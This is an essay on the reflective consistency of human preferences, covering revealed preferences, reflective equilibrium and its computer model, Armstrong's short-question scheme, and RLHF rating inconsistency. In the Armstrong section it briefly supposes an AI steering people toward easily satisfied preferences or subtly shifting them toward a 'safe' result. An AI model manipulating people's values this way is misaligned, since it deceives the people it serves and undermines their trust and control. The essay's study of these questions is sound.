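# Reflective Consistency of Human Preferences: Do Stated Values Survive Self-Questioning?

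## What it means for a preference to survive questioning

A preference is reflectively consistent if a person keeps it after examining it and its conflicts with their other preferences. Here, a preference is a ranking of one option above another, however an observer learns of it. People often state one ranking but feel or act as though they held another. One proposal for finding out what they value is to question them by showing them where their answers and actions conflict, letting them think, and seeing which preferences they keep.

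A hypothetical father of two says that he wants his evenings with his children, and he means it. When a late request keeps him at the office, he feels relief, and his immediate thought, before any reasoning, is "good". On most other days he stays until eight even though nobody has asked him to.

### What he says, feels and does

The father's stated preference is what he tells people. His quick "good" is an intuition, a judgment that comes to mind without conscious reasoning, and the relief is the feeling that goes with it. An observer can infer a revealed preference, one that shows in what a person chooses or does, from his late evenings.

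Economists have built a whole method on revealed preferences. Its promise, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, is that an observer can work out from choices both what a person prefers and how strongly. The version most common in machine learning allows for slips. It sets the probability that a person chooses option c as

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

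where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of c, a number for how much the person prefers it, and β measures how reliably he picks the better option (at zero he chooses at random). Suppose the father stays on four evenings out of five. Staying is then four times as probable as going home, so β times the gap in utility is ln 4, or about 1.4, in favour of the office. Researchers have fitted the same formula to the comparisons people make in words, and the father's words would put the gap on the other side. Nor can behaviour settle the matter alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann: the same conduct can fit a person who pursues his preferences and a person who systematically acts against them, and favouring the simpler model does not tell the two apart.

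Some real office workers resemble the father. Arlie Russell Hochschild's book *The Time Bind* centres on a large American company that had introduced family-friendly policies. Only 53 of its 21,070 employees chose part-time work, and two men took paternity leave (Salon, 1997). Hochschild argued that work had become an escape for many Americans, but fear for one's pay or promotion would produce similar numbers.

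Damaske, Smyth and Zawadzki (2014), in *Has work replaced home as a haven?*, tested Hochschild's idea on 122 employed people, who reported their mood and gave saliva samples six times a day for three days. Their levels of the stress hormone cortisol were lower at work than at home. Yet they reported more stress on work days than on days off, and were about equally happy at work and at home. The cortisol difference was larger among people without children at home, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, so it gives little support to the idea that children drive their parents to the office. Cortisol is also a measure of strain and doesn't directly show what anyone would choose, but it can evidently differ from the stress people report.

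### Unconscious preferences and "real" ones

An unconscious preference here means a disposition that an observer infers from someone's behaviour or reactions and that the person does not report. It does not require a second agent inside the person with plans of its own. The father may have an unconscious preference for the office in this sense. But if he notices his relief and admits to it when a friend asks, the preference was never unconscious, and he had just not mentioned it.

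An analogy in *On Unconscious Influences (Part 1)* (2017) shows how such a disposition could work. A blind man with a guide dog decides where to walk partly by which way the dog pulls. The dog's wants therefore affect his route, but he does not know exactly what they are or how much each one contributed. The accompanying test is whether people can correctly answer hypothetical questions about their own decisions. The father might say that on a quiet Thursday, with no work waiting, he would leave at five. If that Thursday comes and he stays, something missing from his account of himself is affecting his decision.

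The father may stay late out of habit or because he likes the silent office, rather than to avoid his children. Philosophers of desire have long pointed out that a tendency to act is weak evidence of a want, since someone who stutters has a tendency to stutter but no desire to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives a more careful version of the action-based theory, on which to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. On that theory, if the father stays late in order to spend the evening at his desk, he desires to spend it there. Rival theories identify desire with a disposition to take pleasure in a thing, which again points to the office, or with believing the thing good, which points to home. Holistic theories require enough of these signs together, and may not settle what he desires.

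Scott Alexander's blog post *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* compares two accounts of a man who drinks and says he wants to stop. On what Alexander calls the naive theory, the man wants to stop and an unconscious force hijacks his actions. On the cynic's theory, he wants to drink and his conscious mind hijacks his account of himself. Alexander argues that both theories describe the same facts. In each, the conscious mind determines what the man says and the unconscious mind determines what he does, and the theories differ only over which mind's preference to call real. He notes that even the word "revealed" favors the unconscious mind, since it implies that a purchase shows what a person really wants. Alexander sides with the conscious mind because it can reason and respond to morality.

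The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes the opposite view. He writes about belief, but one of his examples could be the father: *Some Pragmatic Considerations Against Intellectualism about Belief* (2016) mentions a person who sincerely says that family matters more than work and consistently puts work time first. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2017) argues that such a person is in an in-between state, neither plainly believing what he says nor plainly failing to. Schwitzgebel argues that crediting him with the belief because he says it would let him feel comfortable about himself too easily and give him no reason to look at how he lives. A reader of the 2016 post objected that an observer looking for a motive in someone's behaviour can find almost any, which seems a fair worry about the father as well.

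Although Alexander and Schwitzgebel reach different conclusions, both think that the facts don't settle which label to use and that people choose one for a purpose. *The limits of introspection* is more sceptical. It argues that there are no true preferences, only tendencies that vary with the situation and that people categorise afterwards. Yet it suggests we could keep the notion of a true preference by looking to the tendencies people have in reflective equilibrium, which they reach by adjusting their principles and their judgments about cases until these fit together.

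### Coherence, stability and reflective consistency

Preferences can hold up in several ways, and it is easy to take success at one for success at another.

A person's preferences are coherent if they do not contradict one another at a given moment. Logicians state this exactly, writing A ≻ B for "A is better than B". Asymmetry requires that if A ≻ B, then not B ≻ A. Transitivity requires that if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she prefers. She walks into a shop with A and pays to exchange it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has the stamp she started with and thirty cents less, and the dealer can repeat the same trades.

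A person's preference is stable if he gives the same answer when asked the same question later. Reflective consistency concerns what happens in between, when he examines his preferences, sees where they conflict, and keeps them or gives them up.

Any one of these can hold without the other two. A woman might rank a quiet evening above a film and a film above a party on Monday, then reverse the order on Tuesday. She is coherent, because each day's ranking is free of contradiction, but she is not stable, and she drops whatever she has just said as soon as a friend asks her to think it over. A man might have only stable preferences. For ten years he has said that he would rather have a pay rise than a shorter commute, a shorter commute than more holiday, and more holiday than a pay rise. These answers are inconsistent, and when his wife becomes the first person to put them side by side, he is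 embarrassed and takes one back.

A person can see a conflict among her preferences and keep it, as an example from the literature on transitivity shows. A woman chooses among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a blue and a green ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is prettier and the other balls are equally attractive. She prefers box 2 to box 3 only because of the green ball, and box 3 to box 1 only because of the blue. She sees that her preferences form a circle, checks each comparison, finds a good reason for every one and stands by all three. Her preferences are incoherent, but they have survived examination. If her taste in colours has changed by next December, she may defend a different circle, so they are not stable either.

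Many economists would say she is making a mistake, since they treat transitivity as a condition of rationality, and a dealer could try the stamp trick on her. But the trick works only if she ranks the boxes the same way after spending money as she did before, and critics of the argument deny that she must. It is therefore disputed whether reflection ought to remove such a conflict, and a definition of reflective consistency should not settle the question in advance.

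The father shows why a test of coherence can miss the problem. His statements are coherent, and he has made them for years. His conduct is also consistent, since he chooses the office over home night after night. The contradiction appears only when someone compares his statements with his conduct. He may then start leaving at five, concede that he likes the office better than he thought, or go on saying one thing and doing the other. He may also say that he wishes he did not feel the relief, which is a meta-preference, a preference about his own preferences.

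Another, more mundane explanation of his case is that preferences can reverse as a reward gets closer. Some people would take one apple today over two tomorrow, but would rather have two apples in 51 days than one in 50. If they still favor the immediate apple when day 50 arrives, they will change their choice. Psychologists explain this pattern by hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. The father may truly prefer an evening at home when he thinks about it at breakfast, and still truly prefer another hour at his desk when five o'clock comes.

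A change of preference is not always a fault, since tastes change with age and experience. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that laypeople's choices about hypothetical kidney patients can shift within days, but repeated surveys of this kind measure only stability. Reflection does not reliably make preferences more stable either. In experiments reported in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation* (Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, 2009), people who deliberated about their preferences were less consistent in their evaluations than people who did not.

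### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Theorists of artificial agents use the term "reflective consistency" in a different sense. They ask which designs a machine would approve if it could change its own code or build a successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* gives the example of a satisficer, an agent content with any option whose expected value is good enough. It would approve of building another satisficer, so it is reflectively consistent. But it might also approve of building a maximizer, an agent that always seeks the highest expected value, because the results would be good enough too. Yudkowsky therefore does not call the satisficer reflectively stable, a stricter term for agents that will build only successors that think as they do in the relevant respect.

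Yudkowsky's plainest illustration, in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, is Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people because he does not want to kill anyone. A machine that wanted only paperclips would likewise refuse a pill that would stop it wanting them, even if nobody had shown it a conflict among its goals. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) applies this sense of the term to language models and examines whether an AI's good behaviour must survive the option of self-modification before people can safely delegate work to it.

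People cannot edit their preferences to match what they endorse, as a self-editing machine could. Francis Hutcheson held in 1738 that nobody can raise a desire directly by willing it, and most of his contemporaries agreed. The father can disown his relief completely and still feel it again the next evening. For a person, then, keeping a preference after reflection covers at least two things, what he endorses and what he goes on feeling and doing.

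### Why the question arises for AI

Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare the chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developers tune the chatbot to score well on those predictions. A judgment that someone made once, perhaps in a few seconds, becomes part of what the chatbot is trained to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this method treats preferences as fixed, complete and independent of context.

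Raters seldom see the same output twice, so developers rarely learn whether a rater would repeat a verdict. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated ratings in PRISM, a public collection of conversations that people scored from 1 to 100. One annotator had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Among 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges rated by the same person, 136 had scores that differed by 15 points or more. In a second dataset, on harmful requests, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues do not want to abandon human feedback, and they expect people's verdicts to be stable where one answer is clearly better. It is still unclear whether leaving out inconsistent annotators produces better models.

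Their checks test stability and coherence by comparing a rater's answers across time, wording, order of presentation and related questions. The annotator who gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 never had to look at all three together and say which she would keep.

In the same dataset, people's stated priorities matched their ratings on one measure but not on another. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 participants who said how much seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses. People who prioritised a quality favoured models that other participants saw as strong on it, but they did not favour responses that scored higher on a measure of that quality computed from the text. Part of the gap between what people say and what they reward may thus come from how researchers measure those qualities.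 Similarly, the father may mean dinner and a story by "evenings with my children", while the observer is counting hours in the house.

Two questions remain. When people re-examine their values, do they resolve the conflicts, defend them, or give the answer they think the questioner wants? And when what they say afterwards differs from what they said, felt or did before, which should count as what they value?

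## Proposals to find a person's values by questioning them

Philosophers developed reflective equilibrium, in which a person goes back and forth between her principles and her judgments about cases, long before anyone considered having a machine do the questioning. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that a computer estimate a person's answers to many short questions and combine them by formula. The two proposals differ most in how much thinking a person should do before her answer counts.

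### Reflective equilibrium

Nelson Goodman described how people adjust rules and particular judgments to fit each other in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), though his subject was inference, not values. In his view, a rule of inference is justified if it fits the inferences people accept, and an inference is justified if it fits the rules. People amend a rule if it leads to a conclusion nobody can accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. Goodman admitted that this is circular but did not consider it a defect.

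Four years earlier, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (Rawls, 1951) had proposed a three-step procedure for moral questions. The first step is to pick competent judges, who need only normal intelligence but must know the relevant facts, be willing to reconsider, and be able to imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. The second step is to keep only their considered judgments. A judgment counts as considered only if the judge has looked into the case, has heard everyone concerned, feels certain, and has nothing to gain or fear from the verdict. She must not have derived the verdict from a moral principle, because then it could not be used to test that principle. Competent judges at other times and places must also have decided similar cases the same way. The third step is to look for a few principles that any competent person could apply to the same cases to reach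 the same verdicts.

Rawls then tests the principles, partly by looking at cases where they conflict with people's judgments. People often blame someone for a character trait that he could not have changed even if he had chosen to. Rawls writes that when somebody points out that this conflicts with the rule against condemning people for such traits, they frequently withdraw the blame and keep the rule. He offered this as common experience, and psychologists have since run experiments on such conflicts.

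Rawls's filter would exclude what the father who stays late at the office thinks about his own evenings, because his own interests are at stake. The filter makes sense for a judge dividing something between other people, but much less sense for a man trying to find out what he wants, since his own interests are what he is asking about.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls named the method "reflective equilibrium" and described it as something a single person could do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he now asked only that she be reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and without a stake in the answer, and that she set aside judgments she makes hesitantly.

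Suppose the father tries it, ignoring the condition about having no stake. He judges that he should have gone home last Thursday, when he had no work to do, and that he was right to stay on the night the company's servers failed. A principle that fits both judgments is that he may give an evening to work only when putting the work off would do real harm. But his children have swimming practice until eight on Tuesdays, and he sees nothing wrong with staying at his desk then. He can narrow the principle to evenings when the children are at home, or he can decide that he ought to be at the pool. Either change makes his principle and his judgments consistent again, and he goes on to the next case.

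If the father stops once a principle matches his original judgments, perhaps after small repairs, he has reached what Rawls called a narrow equilibrium. To reach a wide one, he also considers rival principles and the arguments for and against them, and he may end up far from where he started. Daniels (1979), in *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics*, argued that the common picture of a moral theory, as a set of judgments plus the principles that account for them, leaves out a third set of beliefs: the background theories from which the arguments come. The father's background theories might include a view about what children need. Daniels required such theories to have some support of their own. If the father believes that children need both parents at dinner only because he feels guilty on Thursdays, that belief adds no support to his principle.

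The full version of the wide method requires a person to consider every plausible principle and every relevant argument, and Rawls doubted that anyone could do this. The method also works only on a person's judgments, so even an elegant principle changes nothing until she finds it persuasive. Likewise, the father's relief at the office has no effect unless he takes it as a reason for something.

### A version that a computer can run

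Seventy years after Goodman, Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, still describe the method in much the same terms. Critics have long complained that this is too vague to assess. The same three philosophers had answered them with a computer model. In Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, an imaginary person has a set of commitments, which are sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles. The model scores the pair in three ways:

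- Account is high when the theory implies what she accepts and nothing else. A commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply costs 1 point, and an implication she has not accepted costs 0.3.
- Systematicity is high when few principles imply many sentences.
- Faithfulness is high when she has kept her initial commitments. Dropping or denying one costs a point, and adding new ones is free.

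The program turns each of these into a number between 0 and 1 by the rule 1 − x², where x is the shortfall as a fraction, so a second lapse costs more than the first. In the main examples the total is

Z = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

The person first holds her commitments fixed and adopts the theory that gives the highest Z. She then holds the theory fixed and adopts the commitments that give the highest Z. She repeats the two steps until neither changes anything.

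In one test case she begins with five judgments, numbered here 1 to 5, that do not contradict one another. Principle P implies 1, 2 and 3 and rules out 4. Principle Q implies 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 2. The published formulas give the following scores:

1. She adopts Q as a principle, together with judgment 1, which Q does not cover. Z is 0.970.
2. She accepts everything this theory implies, and so reverses herself on judgment 2. Z rises to 0.987.
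3. She stops treating judgment 1 as a principle, because one principle is simpler than two. Z rises to 0.991.
4. She gives up judgment 1 altogether, since her theory no longer implies it. Z rises to 0.992, and nothing further improves it.

She ends with Q and judgments 3, 4 and 5. But P together with judgment 5 would have scored equally well at the first step, and the program breaks ties at random. With P, she would have reversed herself on 4, dropped 5 and ended with judgments 1, 2 and 3, so judgment 3 is the only one she keeps in both cases.

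Judgment 1 conflicted with nothing, and she lost it because no remaining principle implied it. That may be acceptable in a theory of justice, where an isolated verdict is suspect, but it is an odd way to find out what someone values. The father's liking for a silent office is just as real even though it follows from no principle. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the weights. By the same formulas, she would keep judgment 1 if the weight on faithfulness rose from 0.10 to 0.12 and the weight on systematicity fell to 0.53. Beisbart and colleagues make a related point about old disputes over reflective equilibrium. Critics have called it too conservative, and defenders have said that it removes inconsistencies, but both claims depend on weights that nobody had specified.

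Whatever the weights, the process always stops, and Z never falls along the way. It can stop short of the best available state because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments. In 500 runs from random starting commitments, 95% of the end points had the highest possible Z. Of those, 75% were also full equilibria, in which the theory implies all the commitments and nothing more, so about 71% of all runs reached a full equilibrium. When the researchers varied the weights at random instead, about 57% did.

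These runs used a topic of only seven sentences. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated the original model and three variants over a much wider range of set-ups. Performance depended so heavily on the weights and the number of sentences that they drew no general conclusion about how well any of the four models works. The high success rates in the first simulations are therefore weak evidence about how the method would work for a person with hundreds of opinions. Reaching equilibrium individually also does little to bring people into agreement. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model in which every individual is sure to reach equilibrium, and found that a community seldom converges on a small number of equilibria.

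The program also searches in a way no person does. A person can accept, deny or have no view on each sentence, so seven sentences allow 3⁷ = 2,187 sets of commitments, and a hundred would allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that a more realistic version could change one commitment at a time, which is closer to Goodman's description of the process and to how a conversation goes.

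### Armstrong's short questions

Armstrong's 2019 scheme would produce a utility function for one person at about one moment. The function would give every outcome a number on a single scale, and an AI could use it as a guide. Armstrong does not think people's preferences have this form, but he chose it because he expects an agent that can modify itself to keep a utility function more reliably than a set of conflicting preferences.

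Armstrong's proposal starts with what he calls partial preferences. A partial preference is a comparison, within the mental model a person uses to think about something, between two situations that differ in only one respect. "I wish I was rich" is one of his examples. The father has at least two about his evenings: that another quiet hour would be pleasant, and that it would be sad to find the children asleep. Each is weighted by how strongly he feels it. Armstrong looks inside the mental model because he and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot show what someone prefers. He concedes that calling these comparisons "preferences" is his choice and that no fact compels it.

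At any moment a person has very few such comparisons in mind, and the obvious way to bring out more is to ask. Armstrong's questions are "one-step hypotheticals", brief prompts that make someone consider a situation without a long description or a chain of argument. The situation can be strange. For example, he could ask whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights.

He keeps the questions short because asking can create a preference that was not there before, and a longer exchange gives the questioner more room to push someone towards an extreme. A machine that will later have to satisfy the preferences it finds might even have an incentive to steer people towards ones that are easy to satisfy. He also distrusts long solitary thought, because values may drift over the years for no good reason, so he wants something close to a person's first reaction.

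Armstrong imagines each question as the first one the person has been asked in, say, a week, so that earlier questions don't affect the reaction. But this allows only one question a week, and the scheme calls for a vast number. Armstrong accepts that nobody could collect the answers and that the AI would have to estimate them, so in practice the scheme would rely mostly on predicting what people would say if asked.

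In 1951, Rawls proposed nearly the reverse. He excluded hypothetical cases and preferred familiar problems that people had already had a chance to think over. Armstrong admits hypothetical cases but gives less weight to answers about extreme ones, where ordinary concepts may break down. A first reaction shows the least influence from the questioner, but the person has also examined it the least and might reject it after a minute's thought.

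Many people would say that they want to be open to argument, so that hearing a convincing case that something is good would lead them to prefer it. Armstrong counts this wish only when the argument is short. Otherwise it would allow the long persuasion he meant to exclude, and he observes that many different theories can sound convincing. The scheme would therefore override the wish of a person who sincerely wants to follow a long argument wherever it leads.

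From the estimated answers, the AI would build the utility function in stages:

1. It groups together partial preferences about similar things and extends them to situations the person has never considered.
2. It uses her meta-preferences to raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern.
3. It looks for the single utility function that comes closest to satisfying all the weighted preferences.

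A meta-preference can reduce the weight of another preference without overriding it. The father's wish not to feel relieved would reduce the weight of his liking for the office, perhaps to zero if the wish were strong enough. A vague wish to be more conventional need not overrule someone's love for an unsuitable partner. People can also have preferences about the method itself, such as wanting it to favour simple values. Armstrong prevents circularity by arranging meta-preferences in levels, so that each one affects only those below it. He has no complete solution for a preference that refers to itself, such as a wish that all simple wishes count for less.

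Very general preferences constrain the rest. If a mistaken extension of someone's views on pain and autonomy began to favour killing everyone, her strong preference against that would counteract the error. Armstrong would still have the designers check the finished function for disasters, because some of the designers' worries are about the whole procedure and don't fit into it as another preference.

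Armstrong says that his procedure of asking short questions does not produce a reflective equilibrium. It corrects preferences that rest on factual mistakes, such as wanting to date someone in the false belief that it would bring happiness and respect. It does not improve the person's character, so a selfish person would get a selfish utility function. Armstrong describes his questions as a tentative first step towards coherent extrapolated volition, a better-known and more ambitious proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

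### The sorting robot

Armstrong illustrates the scheme with a robot that sorts "rubes" (red cubes) and "bleggs" (blue eggs) into bins. It gives slightly different answers when the wording of a question changes, so its preferences have average weights:

| The robot prefers | Weight for rubes | Weight for bleggs |
|---|---|---|
| the right bin to the wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
| the right bin to the floor | 12 | 9 |
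| the floor to the wrong bin | 12 | 9 |

These answers are inconsistent. If the right bin beats the floor by 12 and the floor beats the wrong bin by 12, the right bin should beat the wrong bin by 24, but the robot gives 20. The rule for resolving this comes from *toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*, which treats the weight of each preference as a target for the difference in utility between two outcomes. The best utility function has the smallest total squared error from these targets, with errors on stronger preferences counted more heavily.

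Let a rube on the floor be worth 0, a rube in the right bin u, and a rube in the wrong bin −u. The quantity to minimise is then

20(2u − 20)² + 12(u − 12)² + 12(u − 12)²

Setting its derivative to zero gives 208u = 2,176, so u is about 10.46. The gap between the bins is then 20.9, much closer to the robot's direct answer of 20 than to the 24 its other answers imply. The same calculation gives 8.60 for bleggs. If every miss had counted equally, the figure for rubes would have been 10.67, so the designer's choice of formula affects the compromise, though only slightly in this case.

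The robot also has a meta-preference, of weight 1, that it should treat rubes and bleggs symmetrically. This lowers each rube weight by 1, to 19, 11 and 11, and raises each blegg weight by 1, to 18, 10 and 10. Refitting the function gives 9.84 for rubes and 9.22 for bleggs. These values are closer than before but still unequal. A meta-preference of weight 1.5 would have made them equal.

A second meta-preference, of weight 2, is that only preferences about the bins should matter. It removes the robot's two preferences about objects on the conveyor belt, which have weights of 2 and 1. This also happens to fix a problem with the values the procedure had assigned. The robot dislikes seeing a blegg move along the belt, but it has no preference between a blegg on the belt and a blegg on the floor. The procedure filled this gap by setting the average value of the two equal, which gave some positions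 on the belt a positive value that nothing the robot said supported. Armstrong calls these values "very odd".

It might also wish to give less weight to answers that varied with the wording, for example by subtracting from each weight its standard deviation, a measure of how far the answers spread. Following that wish completely would reduce the two values to 9 and 8.40. Under this approach unstable answers still count, but for less, whereas Rawls would have disqualified them.

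The robot never looks at 12, 12 and 20 together and says which number it would change. The formula finds a compromise, which the robot might or might not endorse. Asking it would be easy here. A real person has many thousands of partial preferences, too many for anyone to review, and that is a fair reason for wanting a formula. But she could still look at the largest conflicts.

New kinds of object cause a further difficulty. When purple cubes arrive, the robot could ignore them, treat each as half a rube, or use spare bins for things in between, and all three are consistent with its earlier answers. One reader of Armstrong's proposal raised a similar problem for human values. He valued happy conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell which physical systems have them, so he could not see how standard machine learning would extend his preference to every possible world. Armstrong agreed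 that it could not yet do so, but said the problem belonged to an earlier stage, in which the AI works out what a person's concepts refer to.

Armstrong expects that most people would answer "no!" if an AI told them what they really prefer, if only because they dislike having values handed to them. He suggests letting the person help build the function, and also raises the possibility of the AI subtly shifting her preferences towards a result already known to be safe. Another reader objected that people who discovered this would trust the AI less and rebel more. Shifting preferences would also defeat the purpose of asking short questions, which was to learn people's preferences without changing them.

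### When the order of questions decides the answer

Armstrong distrusts long reflection partly because he worries about path dependence, where the outcome depends on the order of the questions or arguments. For example, a person's conclusion may depend on which of two philosophers she meets first. One possible reply is that the questioner could tell her she would have reached a different view had she met the other philosopher first, and ask what she thinks now.

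A small example shows how order can matter and how much the reply helps. Suppose the father has three commitments: to be home for dinner every weekday (A, strength 3), to accept a promotion that would mean early starts and late evenings (B, strength 2), and to go running every morning (C, strength 1). B conflicts with both A and C, but A and C are compatible. Whenever he notices a conflict, he drops the weaker commitment.

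If he first notices that the promotion would conflict with his dinners, he turns it down and keeps both the dinners and his morning runs. If he first notices that it would conflict with his runs, he gives up running for the promotion. When he later sees that the promotion also conflicts with his dinners, he turns it down and is left with only the dinners.

The fix is to restore a dropped commitment when it doesn't conflict with anything he still holds. Once he drops the promotion, running is restored, and both orders lead to A and C.

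This does not always work. It fails if he has a fourth commitment, to rest his bad knee (D, strength ½), which conflicts only with running. If he notices the A–B conflict and then the C–D conflict, he ends with dinner and running. If he notices B–C and then A–B, he drops running and then the promotion, and ends with dinner and a rested knee. Running cannot return because it conflicts with resting the knee, even though he cares more about running.

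A stronger rule also solves this problem. He takes back a dropped commitment if it is stronger than everything he holds that conflicts with it, and then drops those weaker commitments. If the strengths are fixed and all different, and he eventually checks every conflict and every possible return, the order in which he checks them doesn't affect the result. The strongest commitment always stays, so he permanently drops whatever conflicts with it. The strongest of those that remain is then equally safe, and the same reasoning applies to each commitment down the list.

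With equal strengths, the result can again depend on order or chance, as it did between principles P and Q. Beisbart and colleagues left strengths out of their model to keep it simple, and say that adding them would be straightforward. But the strengths of a real person's commitments may change as he answers questions. Suppose each commitment the father defends gains 2 points because he has argued for it. If he compares the promotion with running first, the promotion wins and rises to 4, which is enough to beat dinner at 3. He ends with B alone. If he compares the promotion with dinner first, dinner wins and he drops the promotion, so he ends with A and C. The two results share no commitments, and neither rule about returning helps, because each set of survivors is now stronger than whatever it displaced.

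A result can be wrong even if it is the same in every order. Suppose the promotion has a strength of 5, dinner 4 and running 3. Under the stronger rule, the promotion always wins because it is stronger than either of the others alone. But dinner and running have a combined strength of 7, and if the father would rather have both than the promotion, the result is wrong in every order. A questioner who only compares two commitments at a time would not discover this.

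In the first example, telling the father about the order is enough. He sees that he gave up running for nothing and takes it back. If arguing has changed how strongly he holds his commitments, he sees two sets of commitments, each free of conflict, and has to choose between them on some other ground. He might say that he got carried away while defending the promotion, which would be a reason to discount that path. He might be content with either set, in which case the questioner has learned something true about him but has no single ranking to report. Or his choice might depend on which set he hears about first. The questioner could test for that by predicting his answer in each order or by trying both orders on different people, but the father can hear only one set first.

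## Experiments on whether introspection reports what people prefer

Reflective equilibrium and Armstrong's short questions both start from a person's own answers. If she cannot tell what she wants by introspection (looking inward), those answers are an unreliable starting point. Psychologists have tested introspection for half a century, and their best-known results are discouraging. But most of those experiments tested whether people know why they chose something, or whether they notice when somebody alters their answer. A person could fail both tests and still know which option she prefers.

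### Knowing why and knowing what

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked shoppers which of several articles of clothing was the best quality. In one study, 378 people compared four different nightgowns. In another, 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People favoured the rightmost item in both studies, and they chose the rightmost stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost. No shopper mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered, often with a worried look.

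Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause it, much as an outsider would. They get the right answer when the real cause is obvious, as when a man dislikes a stranger who has just hit him. When it isn't obvious, they miss real influences and report false ones. Students who had memorised the words "ocean" and "moon" together were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent, but explained that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. Other students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, yet 55% said it had lowered at least one of them.

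Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some of the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Position may also have tipped a choice that depended mostly on another factor, in which case shoppers who named that factor were not mistaken. Nisbett and Wilson had picked their test cases partly because they expected people to be wrong about them, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' explanations.

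A shopper who is wrong about why she picked the right-hand stockings has not misreported her preference, since she probably did think they were the best. She formed that preference only when the interviewer asked her to choose among four identical pairs. Nisbett and Wilson themselves say that people know their own evaluations and plans better than any observer does. *Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 philosophical paper, argues that introspection concerns the decision itself, not its causes. That may defend introspection, but it leaves open whether the reasons people give are the ones that led to their choices.

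Nisbett and Wilson also reviewed older experiments that come closer to the question of preferences. In one, people who feared snakes looked at slides while hearing what they believed was their own heartbeat. The beat sped up before electric shocks but never for snakes. These people then went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were not their heartbeat, but they did not say they were any less afraid. In most of the studies in the review, behaviour or bodily reactions changed, but what people said they felt did not reliably change. People's feelings may have changed without their reporting it, but the reports may also have been accurate, since a person can go closer to a snake while just as frightened as before.

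People do much better in more recent experiments by Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. In each of three studies, 300 people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or between two films. The options differed in nine respects, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then said how much weight they had given to each, and the researchers compared these answers with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Observers who saw the same choices, and were paid more for greater accuracy, estimated the weights less accurately than the choosers did, so the choosers must have known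 something that their choices did not reveal.

These results are compatible with the stocking experiment. Morris and colleagues told their participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and labelled every attribute on the screen. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, though the others were nearly as accurate. People seem able to report how they weighed considerations they had attended to, but not influences they would never think of as reasons. The father who stays late at the office could probably say how much pay and travelling time mattered when he took his job, but he might not notice that he stays late mainly when the colleague opposite him does.

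People's accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the researchers' questionnaires about self-insight predicted who would be accurate. Asking people how well they know themselves therefore cannot identify who is reliable.

### Giving reasons can change the preference

If people often guess at their reasons, asking for those reasons might lead them to adopt whatever preference the guesses support. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues tested this on 43 women at the University of Virginia in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993). Each woman looked at two posters of paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three humorous posters, mostly captioned pictures of cats. Twenty-two women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the other 21 wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them rated the posters and then, with nobody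 watching, picked one to take home.

Of the women who had not given reasons, 20 of 21 took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. About 25 days later, an experimenter phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and meant to keep it, how much they liked it, and what price they would sell it for. On a combined scale centred on zero, the women who had given reasons averaged −0.26 and the others 0.26.

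Wilson and colleagues think that the good points of a funny cat poster are easier to put into words than those of a Monet. The women's written reasons favoured the humorous posters more than the control group's tastes would suggest, and their ratings closely followed their reasons, with an average correlation of 0.93. On this account, the reasons faded over the following weeks and the women's usual tastes returned.

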